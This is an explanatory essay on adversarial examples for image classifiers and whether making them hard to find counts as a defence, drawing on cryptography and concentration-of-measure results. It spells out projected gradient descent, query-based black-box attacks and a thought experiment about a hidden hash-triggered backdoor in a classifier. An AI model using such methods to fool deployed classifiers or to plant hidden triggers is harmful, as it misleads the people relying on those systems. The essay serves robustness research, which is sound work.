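# Is it a defence if adversarial examples exist but are hard to compute? Arguments and evidence

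## What an adversarial example is and how one is searched for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a picture of a pig that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a noise pattern at 0.005 of its full strength, the classifier labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence. A person still sees a pig.

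In a survey of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for computing them, and one group showed that deep image networks were easy to fool. Researchers have since produced adversarial examples for speech recognition, text, video and malware detection.

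An attacker has to find the altered input before using it. A defence could therefore, in principle, either ensure that no such input exists or make one too hard to find.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For an image, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually between 0 and 1. The classifier combines $x$ with its parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute a score for each possible label. It returns the label with the highest score.

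The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. This loss is near zero when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each number in $x$, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm that training also depends on, computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few runs of the model, even when the input contains hundreds of thousands of numbers. Mądry and Kolter describe training as changing the parameters to lower the loss, and an attack as changing the input to raise the loss while the parameters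 stay fixed.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Without a limit on changes to the image, the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an input $x'$ as an adversarial example for $x$ if its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and the model misclassifies it. Three measures of distance are common.

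- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single input number. A budget of 0.031, common for small colour photographs, lets the attacker move every pixel at once by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels.
- The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can spread it thinly or spend it all in one place.
- The Hamming distance, or $\ell_0$, counts how many entries differ and ignores by how much. It suits inputs that consist of yes-or-no features.

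All this assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true label as it was, so the budget can't be too large. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can do better than guess. Even smaller budgets describe real attackers only loosely. Someone disguising malware can change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still runs and does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the small-distance setting because it is precise. They also think that a model that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

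Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers, which may be full scores or just the predicted label. NIST calls intermediate cases gray-box attacks. For example, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

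Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally it would refer to the worst point in the allowed region around every test input. The matching quantity for the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

the average, over inputs, of the highest loss that the budget permits. Trying every allowed perturbation would settle the maximum in theory. In practice, as Carlini and colleagues note, exact computation is usually out of reach, so researchers run an attack and report what it achieved. A measured robust accuracy therefore holds only for the attack behind it, and a better attack on the same model can push the figure down.

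The two main defences are adversarial training and certified defences. Adversarial training means computing adversarial examples against a model as it learns and training it on them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's benchmark attack. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one round of it is

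$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the current attempt, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection back into the allowed region. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the allowed region around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and keep only the sign of each entry. Move every input number by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, which is the direction that raises the loss.
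3. Project. Wherever a number has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit. The allowed region for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is a box, so this amounts to clipping each number separately.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the label flips or the loss stops rising. Then restart from another random point, and keep the best result of all the runs.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, changing one input does not reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker may as well move them all by the full step. The attack can therefore use only the sign of the gradient and ignore the information about which inputs matter most. An earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a quick way to generate examples,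 and it is often enough against an undefended network.

Extra steps and restarts matter when attacking a defended network. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, and then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right. Its accuracy fell to 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The last attack computes 2,000 gradients per image, fifty times as many as the 40-step attack, and it lowered accuracy by about four more percentage points by finding adversarial examples that the 40-step attack had missed.

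The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks over the allowed region, and gradient steps climb whichever one is nearby. To test whether a longer search would find more, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist where such a search does not reach. A search can also fail because the gradient gives no useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found this problem in most of the new defences it examined.

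### A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs

In a deep network nobody can easily separate what exists from what a search happens to find. In a linear classifier anyone can do it by hand. Take one that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{1000}x_{1000} + b.$$

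Every weight is either 0.1 or -0.1, in no particular order. For one input, the score is 2 and the correct answer is "yes". The attacker may change each value in the input by at most 0.03.

Suppose first that the attacker has the model. The gradient of the score with respect to each input is that input's weight, so the attacker lowers an input by 0.03 where its weight is positive and raises it by 0.03 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by $0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.003$, so a thousand of them lower it by 3, from 2 to −1, and the answer flips to "no". This takes one gradient computation and one step. Projected gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, started from the original input, would reach the same point in three steps, with the score passing through 1 and 0.

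Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays as small as before, so a model as simple as this one can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. They tested this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel.

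The same arithmetic shows when no adversarial example exists. A budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift the score in the example by at most $100\varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02, the score stays above zero whatever the attacker does. This calculation proves that the input has no adversarial example within that budget, and such a proof is called a certificate. At 0.03 no such proof is possible, because an adversarial example exists.

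An attacker with the same budget who knows nothing about the weights could toss a coin for each input, moving it up by 0.03 on heads and down by 0.03 on tails. Each move adds or subtracts 0.003 with equal chance, so the expected total shift is zero and its standard deviation is $0.003 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.095$. To flip the label, the attacker needs a drop of 2, which is 21 standard deviations. At least 834 of the 1,000 tosses would have to come out the right way, when about 500 normally would.

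Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random terms strays far from its mean. Each term here spans a range of 0.006, so

$$P(\text{drop} \ge 2) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\cdot 2^2}{1000\cdot 0.006^2}\right) = e^{-222.2} < 10^{-96}.$$

A machine that had made a billion such attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{27}$ by now. The attacker could continue for many times the age of the universe without finding an adversarial example, and report in good faith that this classifier seems to have none.

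Theory and experiments both show a gap between random and directed changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, in $\ell_2$ distance, as the shortest one that flips the label. They extended the result to classifiers whose boundaries between labels curve only gently. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), found at least a fifteenfold difference in a linear case with 2,500 inputs. Training on random noise also gives little protection against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise of the full budget at every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network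 trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Suppose that the attacker cannot see the weights but can query the model for its score. By changing one input slightly at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls, the attacker can learn the sign of every weight in 1,001 queries, including one for the starting score. The attack then works exactly as before. Many black-box attacks on real networks use a similar idea and estimate gradients from the model's outputs alone. The coin-tosser's search was therefore hopeless mainly because it had no feedback about which changes helped, and less because the coin-tosser lacked the parameters.

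The example is a limited guide to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed near-linear behaviour as the main reason deep networks have adversarial examples, but later measurements count against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around an input, and found that inputs and their adversarial counterparts lay on different linear pieces. The networks it examined were also markedly less linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. The search for an adversarial example in a deep network should therefore not be expected to take only one multiplication.

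In the linear case, though, both attackers search the same box, and the adversarial example is in the same corner for both. Researchers disagree about whether to judge a defence by whether adversarial examples exist or by how hard they are to find. Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as it takes to develop the best attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper on language models, lists computational effort, knowledge and budget among the things that define an attack's capability. Mądry and colleagues, describing what defenders have tried to do, name two quite different aims: to train a model that has no adversarial examples, or at least one whose adversarial examples an attacker cannot easily find.

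## Two meanings of "robust", and the argument that difficulty is enough

Researchers use "robust" for two properties that can look the same in a test. A model has existential robustness if no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. It has computational robustness if no attacker with bounded computing power can find an adversarial example with more than a stated probability, even if such examples exist.

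In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) write that a defence which only makes successful perturbations hard to find has not made the model more accurate under attack, because those perturbations still exist. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) instead treat computational robustness as a goal in its own right and model their definition on those used in cryptography.

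### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between a challenger, who sets up the system, and an attacker, who tries to break it. The system is secure if no attacker of a given kind wins much more often than some base rate. Garg and colleagues' version for classifiers has the following moves.

1. The challenger draws labelled examples from the data distribution $D$ and runs a learning algorithm $L$ on them, which produces a classifier $h$.
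2. The challenger draws one more example $x$ with its true label $y$ and sends both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may run $h$ on any inputs and draw further examples from $D$, and then hands back an input $x'$.

The classifier can return a label or a rejection symbol, $\star$, which marks the input as tampered with. An attacker who has changed the input wins if $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $b$ entries and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor $\star$. An attacker who leaves $x$ unchanged wins if $h(x) \neq y$, so a rejection counts as an error here. Without this rule, a classifier that rejected many ordinary inputs could have a lower risk under attack than with no attacker.

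Garg and colleagues measure distance by the number of changed entries, but the same game works with any other measure. The attacker is black-box by default, and in the white-box variant it also gets the description of $h$.

The adversarial risk is the highest probability of winning that any allowed attacker achieves:

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(L) = \sup_{A}\ \Pr[A \text{ wins}],$$

where $A$ ranges over all attackers with budget $b$, however long they compute. Writing $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(L)$ restricts the attackers to circuits of size at most $s$. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size (the number of gates) stands in for running time. For a single classifier, put $h$ in place of $L$. An unbounded attacker can try every input within the budget, so $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(h)$ is simply the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong already or that have an adversarial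 example.

A learning algorithm is computationally robust with risk $R$ if, for every polynomial $s(n)$ in the input length $n$,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(L) \le R(n) + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The last term stands for a negligible function, which eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$. It allows for lucky guesses. Garg and colleagues also accept concrete versions of the definition, with numbers for the attacker's size and chance of success. A defender with a particular model needs these concrete versions.

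### Measured, bounded and unbounded risk

For any attack $A$ of size at most $s$ that keeps to the budget,

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \;\le\; \mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s} \;\le\; \mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}.$$

The middle term is the best result over a set of attackers that includes $A$, and the right-hand term is the best result over a larger set.

An experiment yields only the left-hand term. When 100 steps of projected gradient descent with 20 restarts reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network to 89.3%, this showed that the risk against all attackers of that size is at least 10.7%, but it set no upper bound on that risk. A certificate sets an upper bound on the right-hand term, and therefore on the other two. Computational robustness is an upper bound on the middle term, and no routine test measures that.

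In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the distance between the two ends "obscurity". A model's obscurity to an adversary is its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that adversary. The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs has an obscurity of almost 1 to the coin-tosser, at least on the input worked through earlier, and 0 to anyone who takes a gradient step.

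They also measured it on real defences. One defence, which used a second network to clean up each image before classification, kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they ran projected gradient descent on the two networks together. An adversarially trained network, by contrast, had 47% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 51% under a search that uses no gradients. It withstood the gradient attack but not the gradient-free search on only 0.2% of images.

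Obscurity in this sense can have two parts. One comes from a badly chosen attack, as with the image-cleaning network, and disappears under a better attack that uses a similar amount of computation. The other is the gap between the middle and right-hand terms, which no attacker of size $s$ can close. A defence that relies on difficulty needs this gap to be large.

### The precedent in cryptography

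Cryptographers have long relied on such a gap. In a classified memorandum, Shannon (1945) separated the problem of theoretical secrecy, which is whether an enemy with unlimited time can solve a cipher, from the problem of practical secrecy, which is how to make a cipher hard to solve even though a solution is possible in theory. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the version published in 1949, proved that perfect secrecy is possible but requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

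A short key can't meet that condition. Suppose someone encrypts a page of English with a 128-bit key. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can decrypt the page with each of the $2^{128}$ possible keys. Nearly all the results are gibberish, and the one that reads as English is the message. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, Shannon calculated that about 30 intercepted letters are normally enough to leave a single solution. Garg and colleagues point out that every method of encrypting long messages with a short key fails against an attacker with unlimited time. Such methods are still good enough for many purposes because real eavesdroppers don't have unlimited time.

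Shannon measured practical secrecy by the average work, in man-hours, needed to find the key from a given amount of intercepted text. Security engineers call a similar idea the work factor. But according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder thought, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that this principle from physical security applied only "imperfectly" to computers.

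The number of possible solutions is a poor guide to how much work it takes to find the right one. The letter-swapping cipher has 26! keys. Shannon calculated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need an average of three trillion years, though the correct figure is nearer six trillion because he took 26! to be half its true size. Yet people solve these ciphers with pencil and paper. Counting how often each letter occurs in 200 letters of text cuts the number of candidate keys by a factor of about $10^{12}$. If each test could rule out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Shannon considered this possibility of solving for the key piece by piece "the crucial weakness of most ciphering systems".

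Gradient attacks on classifiers exploit the same weakness. The coin-tosser had no way to measure progress, but an attacker who could query the linear model for its score could work out each input separately. A huge space of possible perturbations therefore does not protect the model if the attacker can see partial success.

Mądry and colleagues themselves compared their approach with cryptography, which limits the attacker to polynomial time. They limited the attacker to first-order methods, which use gradients of the loss. They argued that nobody yet understood the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well enough to do otherwise, and that first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in the field.

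The two limits are only loosely analogous. A polynomial-time limit restricts how much computation an attacker can use but allows any algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. A first-order limit restricts the attacker to methods that use gradients, so an attacker can get around it by switching methods, without any extra computing power. A model whose gradients are useless to an attacker can also appear robust under a first-order limit, even if other methods find its adversarial examples quickly.

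### Hardness and secrecy

A search can also be hopeless because the attacker lacks a piece of information, which is easy to mistake for computational difficulty. A thought experiment shows the difference.

Suppose someone deliberately adds a fault to an image classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary photographs. The faulty classifier reads the lowest binary digit of each of the first 128 colour values in an image. If those digits match one particular 128-bit string, it returns a wrong label. Otherwise it works as before. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so changing its lowest digit shifts the brightness by one level, which nobody can see.

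Every image now has an adversarial example within a tiny budget, so existential robustness is lost. But finding one is hard without knowing the string. The output doesn't change until all 128 digits match, so neither gradients nor queries show progress, and a random guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

If the classifier's code contains the string, a white-box attacker can read it and write it into the image. Suppose instead that the code contains only a cryptographic hash of the string. A hash function turns an input into a fixed-length fingerprint. The fingerprint is quick to compute, but for a good hash function nobody knows a way to recover a random input from it that is much faster than trying candidates. The classifier hashes the 128 digits and compares the result with the stored fingerprint. It behaves exactly as before on every image, but reading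 the code no longer reveals the string. The attacker has to try about $2^{127}$ strings on average, which would take a million machines, each testing a trillion strings a second, around five trillion years.

A black-box attacker can't tell these two classifiers apart. With the string in the code, the defence rests on secrecy and ends when the model leaks. With only the hash in the code, it rests on hardness, and the defender can publish everything. (Whoever chose the string may of course have kept a copy, and can then fool the classifier at will.)

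The example also gives a reason to include training in the security game. For any fixed classifier of this kind, a small circuit with the right string wired into it wins every time. Nobody knows which circuit that is, but the maximum is over all circuits, so $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(h)$ is 1 even for modest $s$. If the learning algorithm instead picks the string at random during the game, the attacker has to choose a circuit before the string exists. An attacker who can test $2^{80}$ strings then wins about once in 280 trillion games, provided that the hash function is as good as people believe. Formal hardness is therefore a property of the learning algorithm, and for a single published model we can only say that nobody knows how to find its adversarial examples.

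The usual rule is that a system should stay secure even if an enemy learns everything about it except its key. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this rule in 1883, as *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, recounts. Shannon likewise assumed that the enemy knows the system, an assumption he called pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defences against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that the defence algorithm stays secret, even from black-box attackers. A small secret can be acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each query meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected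 output from the observed one.

Several defences have followed this approach and kept a key secret. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, assume the attacker knows the architecture and the training data but cannot access a secret block of the system. They say explicitly that they don't address the white-box case. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a public algorithm that uses a secret key to transform each image before it reaches the model. The defender can replace the key by retraining.

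Designs that rely on a secret key respect Kerckhoffs's principle, but they don't address whether the difficulty of the search is enough of a defence. Anyone who publishes a model's weights and all the code needed to run it cannot keep a key secret. Hash functions and digital signatures are closer precedents for that case, because checking a hash or a signature requires no secret.

### The argument in four premises

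Spelled out, the case for relying on difficulty goes like this.

1. Real attackers have bounded computing power.
2. Only adversarial examples that someone finds do harm.
3. A defender can make finding them infeasible while the model stays cheap to use.
4. The defender can have good grounds to believe that this has been achieved.

If all four premises hold, the mere existence of adversarial examples is no more an objection to a model than the existence of the right key is to a cipher. The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, and most of the later evidence bears on them. Premises 1 and 2 each need some revision, although they look obviously true.

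### How bounded attackers are

No attacker has unlimited time, so premise 1 is true as stated, but the amount an attacker can compute in a given time grows as machines get faster. Shannon called an exhaustive search through 26! keys "totally impractical", which was true for a machine that tried one key per microsecond. The million machines imagined above would find the right key in about six years on average.

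Cryptographers have a good reply to this. Each extra key bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search but adds very little computation to legitimate use. If attackers' computing power doubled every year for fifty years, fifty more bits would cancel the gain. The defender only has to choose a specific limit for premise 1 (no one will perform more than so many operations during the life of this model) and leave a generous margin.

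The reply depends on the attacker's workload growing much faster than the defender's, and nothing guarantees that for a classifier. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb in which the defender's workload grows faster. If an attacker can perform $T$ operations, about $T^2$ operations are enough for the defender to construct a defence, provided the task allows one under the paper's assumptions. When attackers become ten times faster, a defender who follows this rule has to perform about a hundred times as many operations.

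The rule gives a sufficient condition, so a particular task may have a defence that needs far fewer resources. It also comes from a different game, in which the attacker may submit any inputs, however far from normal ones, as long as the defender can't tell the batch from natural data. Still, the defence it describes demands much more of the defender than adding a bit to a cryptographic key.

### Errors met by chance, and finds that many people share

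An obvious objection to premise 2 is that users can run into an adversarial example without looking for one. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, yet a service that handled a billion such inputs a day would fail about once a day.

Computational robustness covers most of this. The attackers of size $s$ include very simple ones, such as one that adds the kind of noise a cheap camera does. If such noise produced an adversarial example once in a billion tries, this attacker would win one game in a billion, so any valid bound on the risk would have to be at least that high. In the thought experiment, the chance of ever hitting the string would be around $10^{-24}$, even with a billion images a day for a thousand years. Computational robustness doesn't cover accidental changes beyond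 the perturbation budget, such as fog or a tilted camera, but existential robustness doesn't either.

The bound has to be much tighter than it might seem, however, because an attacker with the model can test inputs in private. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of a deterministic detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial inputs. The attacker can generate a few thousand, test them offline and submit only the handful that get through. Each success then takes about a thousand times as much work, which is equivalent to the protection of a ten-bit key. Choosing a detector at random for each input, from a family so large that nobody can find an input that fools them all, removes the benefit of testing offline. This defence also relies on computational difficulty, since the paper allows that such inputs may exist.

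A deeper problem is that attacks can be shared. Once someone finds the 128-bit string, other people can use it on every image and every copy of the classifier without searching. If a search costs a million dollars and a million people use the result, the cost is one dollar each. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows that an attack can in principle be shared across different models too. It uses public-key encryption to construct a learnable classification task for which one attack procedure fools every defender up to a given size, on inputs that those defenders can't distinguish from natural ones.

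Premise 2 still holds, because someone has to find the example first. But the bound in premise 1 must then cover the combined effort of everyone who might search during the model's lifetime. Or the defender can make adversarial examples hard to reuse, as Garg and colleagues do by attaching a fresh digital signature key to each input. How far attackers can reuse their work against real defences is an empirical question.

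Premise 2 is also about security. Carlini and colleagues list other reasons to study adversarial examples, including measuring how far machine perception falls short of human perception. Errors that no one can find in practice still count for that purpose.

### What the other two premises require

Premise 3 requires a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, runs quickly, and resists every attacker up to some size far above the computation needed to run it. The model must do this on the photographs, recordings or texts that people want to classify, and against white-box attackers if the defender publishes it. Attacks must also be hard on average, meaning that the attacker fails on nearly every input the challenger might draw. A proof that some inputs are hard to attack would not be enough, because an attacker might still succeed quickly on 99% of inputs.

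The risk against unbounded attackers must also be noticeably higher than the risk against bounded ones, or the difficulty of finding adversarial examples adds no protection. Garg and colleagues assumed that the learning algorithm is efficient, that anyone can efficiently sample the data, and that distances are easy to check. They proved that, under these assumptions, a noticeable gap between the two risks implies that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, are hard on average and not just in rare cases. This is because a proposed adversarial example can be verified quickly by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier on it. If all problems in NP were easy on average, bounded attackers would do about as well as unbounded ones.

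Computer scientists widely believe that hard problems of this kind exist, so the theorem doesn't refute premise 3. But the existence of such problems doesn't make any given classifier hard to attack. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that for one broad family of data distributions, a polynomial-time attacker always succeeds with a fairly small number of changes, as long as the classifier already gets some constant share of inputs wrong.

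Premise 4 needs evidence of an upper bound on $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}$, the middle term of the ordering. Failed attacks, however many, only give values for the left-hand term. Garg and colleagues note that when the learner and the data source are both efficient, an attacker who can break the defence can prove it by playing the game and winning. A defender has no corresponding way to show that every attacker of size $s$ would lose.

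Shannon described the same predicament for ciphers. Designers had built many systems to resist all the known methods of attack, and those systems led to new methods that broke them. He saw two ways to do better. A designer can describe attacks in terms general enough to cover any method the enemy might use, and build the system to resist everything that fits the description. Or the designer can show that breaking the system requires solving another problem already known to be laborious.

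## Proofs that adversarial examples exist, and when they are quick to find

For some kinds of data, researchers have proved that nearly every input has an adversarial example, whatever the classifier. In the security game, such a proof shows that the risk against unbounded attackers, $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}$, is close to 1. It gives no way to find the examples, so it does not settle the risk against bounded attackers. Researchers have since turned some of these proofs into algorithms that find the examples in polynomial time. Other results show that the search is intractable in general, but this kind of intractability helps a defender very little.

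### Why a small error region is close to almost everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task simple enough to analyse fully. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere it is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent, with each step projected back onto the sphere. This found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

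The reason lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. Nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. In $n$ dimensions the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.045 here. A polar cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, and a typical point is only about that far from it. A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from everything else. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

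$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a second kind of network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, so they could tell from its coefficients whether it had any errors. With an unlimited supply of training points, the network learned a boundary with no errors, and so no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but more than 300 of its coefficients were outside the correct range and it had adversarial examples.

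The underlying phenomenon is concentration of measure, in which nearly all of a space lies within a small distance of any set that isn't too improbable. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that concentration is enough to make a classifier vulnerable if its error rate is above $\alpha(b)$, the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set of probability at least one half.

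1. Imagine that at least half of all inputs were further than $b_1$ from every error. All but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space would lie within $b_1$ of those inputs. The errors take up more than that share, so at least one of them would lie within $b_1$ of those inputs, which is a contradiction.
2. More than half of all inputs are therefore within $b_1$ of an error. These inputs form a set of probability above one half, so extending the reach by another $b_2$ covers all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of the space.

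The proof assumes that the input distribution is concentrated and that the classifier has some initial error, but nothing about how the classifier works. Points on a sphere, normally distributed inputs and strings of independent symbols all have concentrated distributions, so the theorem covers several earlier results as special cases, though with somewhat worse constants.

Whether an adversarial example exists also depends on what counts as an error. In the security game, the attacker wins if the classifier's label for the altered input $x'$ differs from the true label of the original $x$. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead require the classifier's label for $x'$ to differ from the true label of $x'$. The two definitions agree as long as changes within the budget never alter the true label, but in concentrated spaces that assumption often fails.

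### Strings of 10,000 bits

Suppose inputs are strings of $n = 10{,}000$ bits, each chosen by a fair coin toss, and some classifier is wrong on a set $E$ of strings with total probability 1%. Nothing else is known about the classifier or $E$.

Let $f(x)$ be the number of bits that an attacker has to flip to turn $x$ into a member of $E$. Flipping one bit changes $f$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any such function of independent inputs. If $a$ is the average of $f$, then

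$$\Pr[f \le a - t] \le e^{-2t^2/n} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[f \ge a + t] \le e^{-2t^2/n}.$$

The function $f$ is zero on $E$, which has probability 0.01. Setting $t = a$ in the first inequality gives $0.01 \le e^{-2a^2/10{,}000}$, so the average distance $a$ is at most 151.7. The right-hand side of the second inequality falls to 0.01 when $t$ is also 151.7. At least 99% of strings are therefore within 304 bit flips of an error, or about 3% of their length. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

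The figure of 304 can't be lowered much. If the classifier errs exactly on strings with at least 5,117 ones, its error rate is about 1%, and 99% of strings are within about 233 flips of an error. Lowering the error rate also makes little difference. Cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the figure only from 304 to 415.

The example also shows why the definition of error matters. Suppose half of all strings belong to class A and the other half to class B. By the same inequality, 99% of strings are within 211 flips of a member of A, and the same share are within 211 flips of a member of B. So an attacker with a budget of 304 flips could change the correct answer for nearly every string. To count the classifier's errors accurately, one has to compare its answer with the true class of the altered string.

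### Why this does not settle the case of images

People recognise objects in photographs accurately, even when the images are slightly perturbed. Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that accurate and robust classifiers must therefore exist for many such tasks.

This also means that photographs can't be concentrated in the way that random bits are. Suppose they were, at a budget too small for people to notice, and that a tenth of them show dogs. Nearly every photograph, including those of cats, would then be within that budget of a photograph of a dog. An unnoticeable change could therefore turn a photograph of a cat into one that people see as a dog, which doesn't happen.

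Several existence theorems use assumptions meant to fit images more closely. Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function generates each image from normally distributed random numbers, and showed that every classifier of such images has adversarial examples. Dohmatob (2019), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, assumed a transportation-cost inequality, which implies concentration. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that the handwritten digits of MNIST may not satisfy this inequality, although robustness on them did drop suddenly as perturbations grew.

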